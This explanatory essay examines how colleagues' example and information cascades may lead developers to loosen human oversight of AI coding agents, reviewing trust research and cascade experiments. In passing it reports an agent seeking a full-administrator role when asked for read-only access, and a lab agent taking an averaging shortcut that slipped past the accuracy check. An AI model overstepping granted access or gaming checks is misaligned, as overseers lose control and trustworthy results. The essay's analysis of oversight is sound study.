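# Social proof and the erosion of human oversight over autonomous AI agents

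## What do social proof, trust and oversight mean when the tool is an AI agent?

Social proof means taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what is correct or safe. AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks by acting on files, software or websites. Social proof matters for these agents because few users can measure how well an agent works. Users still need oversight, which is the ability and practice of noticing, stopping or correcting what an agent does. Someone who sees colleagues give up part of that work may conclude that it is safe to do the same.

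Suppose a software developer joins a team of seven and starts using Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The firm's settings start each session in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in this mode the program stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve that one action. The developer answers prompts all morning, but the other six have stopped doing so. Four of them use auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Two use a bypass mode that skips nearly every check. Nobody on the team mentions any accidents. Then a prompt includes an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, and the developer has to decide whether to take it.

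Either answer is a form of delegation, which means letting an agent act on a person's behalf, with more or less supervision. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) contrasts delegation with consultation, where a person asks an AI system for ideas but still makes the decision.

The developer wants to know the agent's reliability, which is how often it does a given kind of task without a harmful failure. The morning's results are a private signal, evidence that one person has independently of others. The six colleagues' use of the agent is social proof, which is harder to interpret than it seems. From the next desk, the developer can't distinguish auto mode from bypass mode, because both show a screen without prompts. Nor can the developer tell whether a colleague reads every changed line before accepting it or reads none.

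Six colleagues do not necessarily hold six independent opinions. They may be herding, which means making the same choice because they respond to each other's choices. In the extreme case, called an information cascade, people rationally ignore their private information, so their choices add no new information. Colleagues may also agree without having influenced each other, for example because the team lead hired people with similar tastes. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to be connected homophily, and it can easily be mistaken for peer influence.

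The programmer Simon Willison writes on his blog that at a conference in 2026 he asked two Anthropic employees how the company runs Claude Code safely, and they replied that "almost every single person uses auto mode" there. This is good social proof because Anthropic's employees know the product well, though they also sell it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later provided test results and named four companies that already use the mode as standard. Readers can learn from the test results how often the automated check fails, but the list of companies shows them only that others have chosen the mode.

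### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the agent will do the task well, together with a willingness to depend on it. Reliance is using the agent's output or letting the agent act. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, makes much the same distinction. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability on the task at hand.

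People tend to rely more on AI systems they trust, but trust only partly explains their reliance. When Biswas and colleagues gave 240 people a simulated AI system to work with, whether participants accepted its output depended mainly on how accurate they believed it to be. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust in the system and their tendency to follow its recommendations. The square of that correlation is 0.18, so differences in trust account for less than a fifth of the differences in reliance. Some of the remainder will be measurement error, and some probably reflects other motives.

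In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) looked for those motives by interviewing eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems, some right and some wrong, first without labels and then with labels that were either correct or swapped. They rated teaching assistants and instructors as more dependable than AI, and complained about AI's made-up answers and weak mathematics. Yet one said of the AI, "I use it way more than I probably should." The students avoided the teaching assistants for fear of looking incompetent, and took their questions to the AI because it was available at two in the morning and they could ask it without being judged.

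Eight interviews can show that trust and reliance sometimes diverge, but not how often. A 2025 survey of nearly 50,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, gives a broader but cruder indication. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84% used AI tools or planned to, and 46% said they did not trust the tools' accuracy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% used or planned to use AI tools despite not trusting their accuracy.

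How much people check a system also depends on more than how much they trust it. In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the system less looked more at the underlying evidence, but the correlation was weak (−0.29). *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people who talk to chatbots check answers routinely, whatever they think of the system. If that also holds for agents, a developer could come to trust an agent but keep reading its work out of habit, or stop reading it without trusting the agent more than before.

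### Forms of oversight

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over it. They add that a user who delegates to an agent hands over discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides how to reach the goal. Errors can therefore occur both when the agent turns the goal into a plan and when it carries out the plan. The four common forms of oversight cover different parts of this process.

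Approving single actions is the narrowest form of oversight, but it can stop a visibly dangerous step before any harm occurs. In an incident that Anthropic describes, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch, and an attentive person reading the approval prompt could have caught it too. But because each prompt shows only one command, it won't reveal a mistaken approach made up of harmless-looking steps. Approval also works only if the person is still reading by the fiftieth prompt.

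Reviewing a plan catches the larger misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source code until the user accepts it. People seem to take plans more seriously than single requests, since by Anthropic's count they reject 39% of plans and only 3% of single requests. But plan review cannot catch departures from the plan. Agents revise their approach as they run into errors, so the approved plan may describe work that never took place.

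A person who watches the agent and interrupts it can deal with that kind of drift. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists common reasons why Claude Code users interrupt: in 32% of cases to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But an agent can finish a destructive action before anyone has read the line describing it, and it can work for longer than all but a few people will watch a scrolling log. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes.

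An audit after the fact covers the whole record and can reveal faults that the result conceals. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly was close to the true average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they went back over the steps. Reviewing such records is laborious. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An audit also comes too late for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample looked irreversible,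 which is reassuring about the typical action but doesn't show how much harm the worst ones could do.

Switching to auto mode removes one form of oversight and leaves three available. The newcomer could switch and still review plans and read every change before it goes live. Even in auto mode, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on) themselves. Its tests suggest that the automated check stops more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts do, so giving up prompts need not make the work less safe. The worry is premature delegation, which means reducing oversight before the evidence shows that failures are rare or mild enough to justify it. Whether a decision was premature depends on what the person knew at the time, even if nothing later went wrong.

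### How colleagues affect the decision

The six colleagues can push the newcomer towards auto mode in at least five ways.

- Their use is evidence. If competent people run the agent without prompts and nothing seems to go wrong, that is some reason to think it safe.
- The newcomer wants their approval. Besides the descriptive norm, what people in the group can be seen to do, there may be an injunctive norm, what they approve or demand, as when the team lead grumbles about slow colleagues.
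- Blame is lighter when everyone did the same. Someone who loses data in the team's usual mode has made the team's mistake, while someone who chose an unusual mode has to answer for it alone.
- Their checking seems to make one's own unnecessary. With six other people looking at the code, a seventh reader appears redundant, and each of the six may be thinking the same.
- Falling behind them is costly. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), although the more productive developers may be the ones who choose the mode.

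A newcomer who takes colleagues' use of an agent as evidence that it is reliable comes to trust it more. Newcomers can also rely on an agent more without trusting it more, because they want approval, hope any blame will be shared, take comfort in having other reviewers, or fear being slow. These causes may need different remedies. Accurate failure rates would help a developer whom colleagues' example had misled, but would do little for one who is afraid of missing a deadline.

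Little evidence separates these influences. Citing earlier work on legal and organisational settings, Pal and colleagues remark that social proof often supersedes trust based on performance, but they did not test this in their own interviews.

### Why an agent's reliability is hard to see

An AI agent can't be tested as quickly as a pocket calculator. People can check a calculator with a few sums whose answers they know, without relying on colleagues, because the same keys will give the same result today and next year.

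An AI agent's tasks vary, so a colleague's good month of using it to write tests is weak evidence of how well it will handle a change to the customer database. People are poor at judging an agent's reliability separately for each task. Biswas and colleagues had participants use one simulated system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy on each. Participants who finished one task believing the system was 10 percentage points more accurate started the next, unrelated task with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

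An AI agent can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets of tests, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged the scores over tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five, which most users would call good, gives 0.36. Consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability improved only slightly across two years of releases up to mid-2026, while accuracy rose much faster. However, the newest models broke fewer rules and judged their own confidence better.

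A single user can't easily tell how often an agent fails if failures are rare. If every task carries the same risk and failures are independent, an agent that fails one time in a hundred will complete thirty tasks without a failure 74% of the time, and one that fails one time in a thousand will do so 97% of the time. Thirty successful tasks therefore barely distinguish the two agents, though the difference matters a great deal if the failure is a deleted database.

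Other failures are visible, but nobody notices them. A researcher in the fruit-fly laboratory described one that arises when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one counting from zero and the other from one. Every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. Passi and Singh argue that a mostly dependable agent can be harder to oversee than a poor one because its users grow complacent.

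The product also keeps changing. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares this to owning a kitchen knife whose shape, weight and edge keep changing, so the cook has to relearn it each time. A colleague may have come to trust the tool when it ran on a model that the vendor has since replaced, or when its default settings were stricter.

### Starting, continuing and checking less

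Starting to use an agent, continuing to use it and checking it less are three different outcomes, though writers on AI adoption often conflate them. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) found that different factors predicted starting and continuing among engineers at Microsoft. Checking less is separate from both, since a developer can use an agent every day for a year and still read every line it writes. A rise in the number of people who start or continue using an agent is therefore not in itself a sign that oversight has weakened.

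## When does copying other people stop adding information?

A newcomer could still learn something about how well an agent works from how many people use it, but how much depends on how those people decided. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models in which a crowd settles on one choice after only its first few members have contributed any evidence. The crowd can settle on the wrong choice even though everyone in these models reasons correctly and is trying to choose well, not to fit in.

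In the simplest model, people choose in turn between two options. Each has a private signal about which is right and can see what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices or how the choices turned out. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) attribute the loss of information to the hidden signals. If each person could see all the earlier signals, later people would become almost certain of the right answer. But a choice between two options often reveals less than the signal behind it, and sometimes reveals nothing.

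### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Developers decide one by one whether to adopt it, and each runs a private test first. The test gives the right answer with probability p = 0.7, so a reliable agent passes 70% of the time and an unreliable one 30%. A developer who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own test result.

The first developer has only one test result and adopts the agent if it passes. When it passes, the second developer sees the adoption and infers the result. If the agent also passes the second test, the second developer adopts it too. If it fails, the two results cancel out, and the undecided developer goes by the second test and rejects the agent. Either way, an onlooker can infer both test results from the two choices.

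Suppose the first two developers have both adopted the agent. The third developer knows of two passes, so even if the agent fails the third test, passes lead by two to one and adopting is the better bet. The third developer therefore adopts regardless of the test result, and a cascade begins. The fourth developer can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third choice and are in the same position as the third was, as is every developer after them.

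| Earlier choices | Chance that the agent is reliable, from those choices alone | After passing one's own test | After failing one's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70%: adopt | 30%: reject |
| 1 adopted | 70% | 84.5%: adopt | 50%: undecided, so reject |
| 2 adopted | 84.5% | 92.7%: adopt | 70%: adopt |
| 999 adopted | 84.5% | 92.7%: adopt | 70%: adopt |

These figures come from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

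new odds = old odds × P(this choice if the agent is reliable) / P(this choice if it is unreliable)

The odds that the agent is reliable start at 1. The first developer adopts with probability 0.7 if the agent is reliable and 0.3 if it is not, so the first adoption multiplies the odds by 7/3. The second does the same and brings them to 49/9, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84.5%. The third developer adopts with probability 1 in both cases, so the third adoption, like the thousandth, multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them at 49/9.

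Early disagreement only delays a cascade. If the first two developers choose differently, their test results cancel out and the third developer decides as if they were the first. A cascade begins as soon as one choice leads by two, and choices made after that add no information.

To see how often the crowd goes wrong, take the developers in pairs. Both tests are right with probability p² = 0.49, which starts a correct cascade. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)² = 0.09, which starts an incorrect one. In the remaining 42% of cases the pair splits and the next pair begins again. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

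(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%.

The chance that a cascade settles on the wrong choice is 31% when developers' tests are right 60% of the time, and 1.2% when they are right 90% of the time. Cascades also start early. When tests are right 70% of the time, an average of about three and a half developers act on their own tests before a cascade begins, and there is a 98.7% chance that one is under way after ten choices.

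Copying benefits each follower, since a developer who relied on a single test would be wrong 30% of the time, but the group does badly. If 25 developers pooled their test results, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Later developers could have that accuracy if the first 25 all acted on their own tests alone, but those 25 would be giving up their own best choice to benefit strangers. Economists call this an information externality. The outcome also depends on the order in which results happen to arrive. If the first four tests come out pass, pass, fail, fail, everybody adopts, but if the same results arrive as fail, fail, pass, pass, everybody rejects, and a good agent may go unused.

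### What lets new evidence in

A small amount of new evidence can end a cascade. Suppose a thousand developers have adopted the agent, and then somebody publishes another test, no more accurate than the others, which the agent failed. The public odds drop from 49/9 to 7/3. A developer whose own test also fails is now undecided, and so rejects the agent. Choices depend on tests again, so onlookers can learn from those choices. One published failure is enough because the thousand adoptions contained only two tests' worth of evidence.

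A developer with a better test can also go against the crowd. If that test is right 90% of the time and the agent fails it, the odds in the agent's favor become 49/9 × 1/9, or about 0.6, so the developer rejects the agent.

This fragility helps distinguish cascades from other kinds of conformity. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a taste for conformity, or pressure to conform, would make a practice more stable. So if a team keeps using an agent after it does badly in a public test, the members are probably not just inferring its quality from one another. The survey also describes fads, which can arise when the right answer changes over time. Behaviour then changes much more often than the right answer does. The use of AI agents seems prone to fads because vendors keep replacing the models inside them.

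Seeing how earlier adopters fared helps developers more when the crowd has wrongly adopted a bad agent than when it has wrongly rejected a good one, because an agent that nobody uses produces no new evidence. *Cascades with Ratings*, by Conlon, Healy and Yoon, reports an experiment on a laboratory market in which buyers had to leave truthful but noisy ratings. It tested a prediction from an earlier model of Yoon's, in which ratings correct mistakes only when people are buying, and can even leave consumers worse off when the product is good. A few unlucky early ratings could drive buyers away, and no new ratings would then arrive to correct the impression. With AI agents, somebody also has to notice the outcome, and the shifted labels that the fruit-fly researcher described would have earned the agent a good rating.

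A richer set of choices can also reveal more. Suppose that instead of adopting or rejecting the agent, developers gave it a share of their work equal to their estimate of the chance that it is reliable. After two passes, a third developer would hand over 92.7% of the work following another pass and 70% following a failure, so anyone could read the test result from the share, and no cascade would start. But if the team capped the share at 75%, everyone confident enough would choose the cap, and a cascade could form there. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that one extra option can make matters worse if it is an attractive compromise that people choose before using their own evidence. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any point on a line and still end up copying one another, because only the exact right point earns a reward. Users of coding agents mostly have coarse choices, like Claude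 Code's short menu of permission modes.

The strength of the strongest private signals also matters. Signals are bounded if no single one can move a person's belief past some fixed limit, which is 70% for the tests above. In 2000 Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved that people in this kind of two-option model eventually learn the truth if and only if signals are unbounded. With unbounded signals, someone eventually gets evidence strong enough to go against any crowd. The public record never contains more information than about two of the strongest possible signals if signals are bounded, however many people join. Even when people do learn the truth, they learn it far more slowly from choices than they would from the signals themselves.

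An AI agent's failures are probably stronger evidence about its reliability than its successes. Deleting one database can come close to proving an agent unreliable, while a good week proves little if failures are rare. If so, a crowd that wrongly relies on an agent will eventually see strong evidence against it, though perhaps after serious damage, while a crowd that wrongly avoids one may never discover its mistake.

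### When many people consult the same AI

So far every developer has run an independent test, but developers who ask the same chatbot which agent to use have not done so. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models this situation with financial analysts who recommend a stock one after another. Some analysts see the same AI signal, and the rest each get their own signal. Everyone sees the earlier recommendations, but nobody can see who consulted the AI.

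Repeating one signal has two opposing effects. It makes long runs of identical choices more likely, which Wang calls echo-herding. But people who understand this should treat a run as weaker evidence, which Wang calls the echo-discount. The discount can be large. If five developers each adopt an agent because their own test, which is right 70% of the time, came out well, the odds that the agent is reliable are 69 to 1. If all five adopt it because one chatbot with the same accuracy recommended it, the odds are 7 to 3. For an onlooker who doesn't know which of these happened, the odds should be somewhere in between.

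Which effect is stronger depends on how accurate the AI is. When it is less accurate than the independent signals, its users disregard it and follow the crowd before other people do, so the AI's answer never becomes public. If more than half of the people use such an AI, wrong cascades are more common than they would be without it. If only a few use it, the result depends on how undecided people choose. The AI still makes wrong cascades more common if they follow their own signal, but it makes them rarer if they toss a coin, because the AI users delay the cascade and more people use their own evidence before it starts.

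If the AI is more accurate than the independent signals, a single adoption is enough to start the independent developers copying, because the first adopter may have relied on the AI. But an AI user can break the run at any point, even after a thousand adoptions. Suppose this user's AI advises against the agent. The first adopter can't have asked the AI, or they would have received the same advice, and the later adopters were only copying. The whole run is therefore no more informative than one ordinary test, which is less accurate than the AI. The user rejects the agent, and everyone watching can infer what the AI advised.

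Wang shows that when the AI's accuracy is above a certain threshold, the crowd is wrong exactly as often as the AI is. If independent signals are right 70% of the time, the threshold is 84.5%, the same as the belief after two passed tests. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the crowd is therefore wrong 10% of the time, whether a tenth or nine-tenths of the people use it, and no amount of independent testing by the others lowers that figure. Below the threshold, a slightly more accurate AI can make a wrong cascade more likely. This happens at two points when a tenth of the people use the AI, with increases of about three and four percentage points.

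Wang's model includes only one AI and assumes that everyone knows how accurate it is and how many people use it. A development team is unlikely to know both. But the common source could be a popular benchmark, a vendor's announcement or a much-admired engineer instead of an AI.

Language models may be less inclined than people to follow a crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) ran a trading experiment on four models that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. The models traded on their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded that information because of earlier trades in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. The models also stuck to their private information in some cases where the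 earlier trades should have changed their answer. The four models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well out of date. A model that ignores crowds can also still create one, because a thousand people who ask it the same question may all get the same opinion.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory mainly by showing each participant one coloured or lettered ball drawn from an urn. These experiments are much simpler than an office. Participants know exactly how reliable their evidence is, unlike someone who has spent a morning trying out an AI agent, and no team lead is pressing them to hurry. But an urn lets the experimenter calculate how much participants should learn from each other, which is nearly impossible in an office.

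In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), six participants took turns guessing which of two urns was in use. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse, so a single ball indicated the correct urn two times in three. Each participant saw one ball in private, heard all the earlier guesses, then announced a guess and earned $2 if it was right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made them possible.

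People nevertheless followed the crowd less than the theory predicts. In *Fragility of information cascades*, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010) reexamined these data, focusing on cases in which it was rational for participants to ignore their own ball and follow the others. Participants did so 70% of the time. The rate was 64% after two identical guesses and 80% after five, though in theory it should be 100% in both cases.

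The people who followed others also probably weren't reasoning as the theory assumes. With Anderson and Holt's urns, a person who counts guesses gets the same answer as one who applies Bayes' rule. Participants departed from the theory more often when Anderson and Holt used other urns for which counting fails, with six *a* balls and one *b* in the first and five *a* and two *b* in the second. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The rule "follow your own signal" fitted participants' choices much better than Bayesian reasoning did.

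In the basic experiment, the private signal, a drawn ball, is free. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, charged a small price for it. In theory, only the first person should then buy a ball. If the second person's ball agreed with the first person's guess, they would make the same guess, and if it disagreed, the odds would be even. They can therefore do no better than copy the first person, and have no reason to pay for a ball. Everyone after that should copy too, so the group would be right only as often as one person guessing from a single ball.

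Participants bought too many signals and lost money as a result. Kübler and Weizsäcker's statistical estimates suggest that people learn from earlier guesses but don't consider that the earlier guessers were also learning from others. Later participants probably gained from the extra signals, because more of the guesses they saw were based on one. A developer who must spend an afternoon testing an agent that the whole team already uses is similarly tempted to skip the test. If developers resemble these participants, more of them will run it than the theory predicts.

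*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments to find when people would have done better to contradict their own signal, given how the other participants actually behaved. They should have done so whenever their signal was more likely wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, players failed to do it more often than not.

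These much-cited figures were too harsh. Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told the participants the true values. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on the study, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) point out that in four of the experimental set-ups the estimates absurdly implied that the first player would do better to contradict the only evidence available. They used the true values to analyse 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people.

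The bias shrank but remained. People tended to switch to following others when the chance that their own signal was wrong reached 61%, down from 68%. When following others paid more, people did so 60% of the time, compared with the 44% Weizsäcker had found. When sticking to their own signal paid more, they did so 92% of the time. The mistakes mostly cost little, as people earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought when following others paid more, and 93% when sticking to their own signal did.

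Distrust might explain the reluctance to learn from others, since they could have been careless or confused. Conlon et al. (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, tested this by letting participants watch a partner draw balls from an urn. Participants still gave the partner's draws less weight than their own. In an online experiment with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States, participants also responded less to a partner's information than to their own.

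### Do people herd too readily?

This evidence suggests that people copy others too little, especially when the run of earlier choices is short or their own evidence is weak. When runs are longer and people are better informed, the results suggest that they copy too much.

In their fragility experiment, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues let a second group watch the guesses of the first. The first group's balls were right two times in three, and the second group's were right four times in five. People in the second group should always have followed their own ball, which would have broken every cascade it contradicted. They broke only a third of these cascades, and only 15% when they had seen five or more identical guesses. Public evidence was not much more effective at breaking cascades. Anderson and Holt drew extra balls in front of everyone in one version of their experiment, and when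 these contradicted the cascade, it collapsed in only 5 of 13 cases.

One reason is that people find a long cascade more convincing than a short one. Grebe, Schmid and Stiehler (2006), in *Do individuals recognize cascade behavior of others?*, isolated this by replacing the earlier guessers with a computer program that followed, without error, a simple counting rule the 39 participants knew. Participants predicted which urn was in use, stated how likely they were to be right, and named the most they would pay for a chance to win money on the prediction. About 97% of their predictions agreed with the theory.

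Participants' confidence kept rising after the guesses stopped adding information. Those whose own ball contradicted the run put their chance of being right at 49% on average when the cascade was just beginning, and at 75% after three more guesses, which added no information. The correct figure was 60% throughout, so they trusted the short run too little and the long run too much. Only 7 of the 39 participants set prices that rose before the cascade and then levelled off, as they should have. Another 27 wholly or partly missed the fact that the later guesses were copies, even though they knew the rule that produced the copying. This is a problem for Wang's echo-discount, which depends on people noticing that a run may repeat a single source.

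*Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) tested when people follow a crowd instead of their own information. Participants watched a series of public guesses by people whose signals were right 67% of the time. Their own signals were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. Participants with 86% signals should never have followed the crowd, because a run of public guesses contained at most two of the 67% signals. Yet on average they joined the majority once it led by four or more, and they lost so much by doing so that they would have done better without seeing anyone else's guesses. Participants with 57% signals made the opposite mistake. When one public guess contradicted their own signal, they followed the guess only slightly more often than the signal, although the incentive to follow the guess was 1.75 times as strong.

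March and Ziegelmeyer's participants also differed from one another, dividing almost equally into successful learners, conformists who tended to follow too much, and dissenters who tended to follow too little. The dissenters may help everyone else. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Goeree and co-workers (2007) with runs of 20 and 40 guesses, in which people with contrary signals eventually broke almost every cascade. In theory, these people should have followed the cascade, but when they broke a wrong one, the cascade that replaced it was usually right. Long cascades were still hard to break. After a dozen identical guesses, with signals that were right two times in three, the chance of a collapse was below 10%.

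People therefore don't always herd too readily, but they may do so with AI agents. A newcomer seldom has only two earlier choices to go on. They may see six colleagues using the agent and a user count in the millions, and many of those users also looked at what others were doing. In the laboratory, much shorter runs of earlier choices were enough to make people overconfident. The person most at risk is the one with the best evidence, such as an engineer who has tested the agent thoroughly on the team's own code and seen it fail. If that engineer gives way to the majority, the team loses the one test result that might have changed its mind.

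## Does other people's use sway trust more than accuracy does?

A developer choosing an AI agent usually has only rough evidence, unlike the participants in the urn experiments. The developer may know roughly how many people use the agent and perhaps how often it succeeds. Few experiments have compared these two kinds of information, and almost all of them used much simpler tools, such as maze helpers and route planners. They suggest that other people's use can matter more than accuracy when someone is deciding whether to start using an unfamiliar tool. The influence of other people's use tends to fade once people have watched the tool work, although watching it doesn't always show them how accurate it is.

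### Before people have used the tool

The most direct comparison comes from *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), in which people solved mazes against the clock for money and could buy help from an algorithm they knew was imperfect. The experimenters gave participants information about the algorithm's accuracy, about its adoption by others, or neither. Information about adoption affected uptake more than information about accuracy did. It was also associated with lower cognitive load, which the experimenters inferred from physiological measurements.

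Giving more weight to adoption than to accuracy may have been reasonable. Participants had to decide whether the help was worth its price, which depends on more than accuracy. A helper that is right four times in five may not save enough time to justify its price. If many other people paid for it, they presumably expected that it would. But if they chose before seeing any results, their choices may have been weak evidence of its value.

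Whether adoption or accuracy affects trust more also depends on the figures. Learning that 90% of people use a tool should affect trust more than learning that it is slightly better than guessing, but a 55% adoption rate should matter less than 99% accuracy. The maze experiment therefore shows that adoption can outweigh accuracy, but not that it generally does.

Alexander and colleagues found that people who adopted the algorithm after learning about others' use were more engaged in the task and did better at the mazes than people who adopted it without any information. They conclude that sharing adoption figures can raise uptake, and that people perform better when they have a reason to monitor the algorithm.

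This complicates the worry about social proof but doesn't remove it. A person in a maze stays busy and soon reaches a dead end after a wrong turn, but the user of an AI agent may have to stay alert for months while nothing visibly goes wrong.

A later experiment held the accuracy figure constant. In *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (2024), 254 online participants forecast a share price over ten periods. They could base their bonus on their own forecasts or on those of an algorithm, a simple statistical formula. Everyone learned that the algorithm had come within 10% of the true price in six cases out of ten. Half also learned that few earlier participants had used it, and the other half learned that most had. In the first group, 52.0% chose the algorithm, compared with 65.4% in the second.

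People therefore still responded to other people's choices when they were given an accuracy figure. But that figure never varied, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy or other people's choices mattered more. The 13-percentage-point difference is also fairly uncertain (p = 0.03).

Both adoption figures came from one preliminary survey of 29 people, whom the experimenter divided by how much they liked engaging with technology. In the more enthusiastic half, 35.7% had used the algorithm, compared with 71.4% in the other half, which correspond to 5 and 10 people out of 14. The same algorithm could therefore look unpopular or popular, depending on which half the experimenter counted.

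In this case, participants would have earned more by following the crowd. The algorithm's forecasts were off by 8.6% on average, compared with 18.5% for participants who relied on their own, and using it earned a bonus about 63% larger. Even so, 41% of participants turned it down. Social information helped here because too few people were using a good tool. The same influence would do harm if the tool were bad, and nothing in the experiment suggests that participants could have told a good tool from a bad one.

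### After people have watched it work

In both experiments, people made their choice before seeing the tool do anything. An earlier Dutch study, de Vries and Midden's *Modeling the antecedents of system trust* (2003), looked at what happens after people have seen a tool work. Students tried four computer route planners for car journeys, which looked identical but supposedly used different algorithms. The students read that a majority of other people endorsed two of the planners and that only a minority endorsed the other two.

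The students then used each planner to send imaginary cars across London. One planner with majority support and one with minority support consistently favoured main roads, while the other two picked routes at random from a set of alternatives. The experimenters had the students bet credits on the routes to give them a stake in the task. The students rated their trust in each planner from 1 to 7 before and after using it.

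Endorsement strongly affected students' trust in a planner before they used it. The effect disappeared after they used a consistent planner but persisted after they used a random one. The experiment was small, with 24 participants according to the paper, though most of its statistical tests imply 32.

De Vries and Midden explain this with the heuristic-systematic model, a theory of persuasion. In this theory, people normally judge by simple rules, such as "the majority is always right", because these take little effort. They examine the evidence more carefully when they feel less certain than they need to be, for instance because a lot is at stake. On this account, the students could reason about the pattern in consistent routes, but fell back on what other people thought when the routes were random and had no pattern. De Vries and Midden acknowledge that they don't have enough data to validate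 the theory for this use.

However, the students' experience gave them no evidence of accuracy, because they didn't know London's traffic well enough to tell a fast route from a slow one. When a planner kept avoiding some area, they could imagine a good reason, such as roadworks or congestion, whether or not one existed. The majority's opinion lost its influence because the planner behaved regularly, even though a planner can be consistently wrong.

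Later experiments in *Assessing technology in the absence of proof* (De Vries, van den Berg and Midden, 2015) measured trust both by ratings and by how many credits people staked. The route planner's behaviour again outweighed other people's endorsements, but only when it was consistent. Participants also trusted planners more when the routes looked plausible, but the effects of consistency largely remained regardless of plausibility.

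An AI coding agent that always reads the relevant files, makes a small change and then runs the tests looks competent. A developer who watches it do this for a week may rely less on colleagues' opinions without learning how often the changes are correct. The developer's trust would then be based on direct experience but still be badly calibrated.

### The case for performance

In their review of earlier work, Biswas and colleagues write that meta-analyses consistently identify perceived reliability or accuracy as a primary source of trust and reliance. This finding and the maze experiment's result can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because social proof could be one reason people perceive an agent as accurate. A developer may believe that an agent is accurate after testing it, or because six competent colleagues use it. In either case, researchers will find that people who think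 the agent is accurate also trust it more.

Surveys of technology acceptance have a similar problem. They commonly ask whether a tool would help respondents do their job, and whether people who matter to them think they should use it. The second question measures an injunctive norm. Someone who sees colleagues using an agent and concludes that it must work well would report this as expected usefulness, not social influence. A strong result for usefulness and a weak one for social influence would therefore be poor evidence of how much people learn from each other's behaviour.

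Experiments that vary the performance information avoid this problem, and they show that this information matters. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes a study of more than 1,000 people who chose between an algorithm and a human in scenarios about online dating and shares. When participants read that the algorithm had a better chance of success, they were on average much more likely to choose it. They were also more willing to let it invest money if they could see its choices first.

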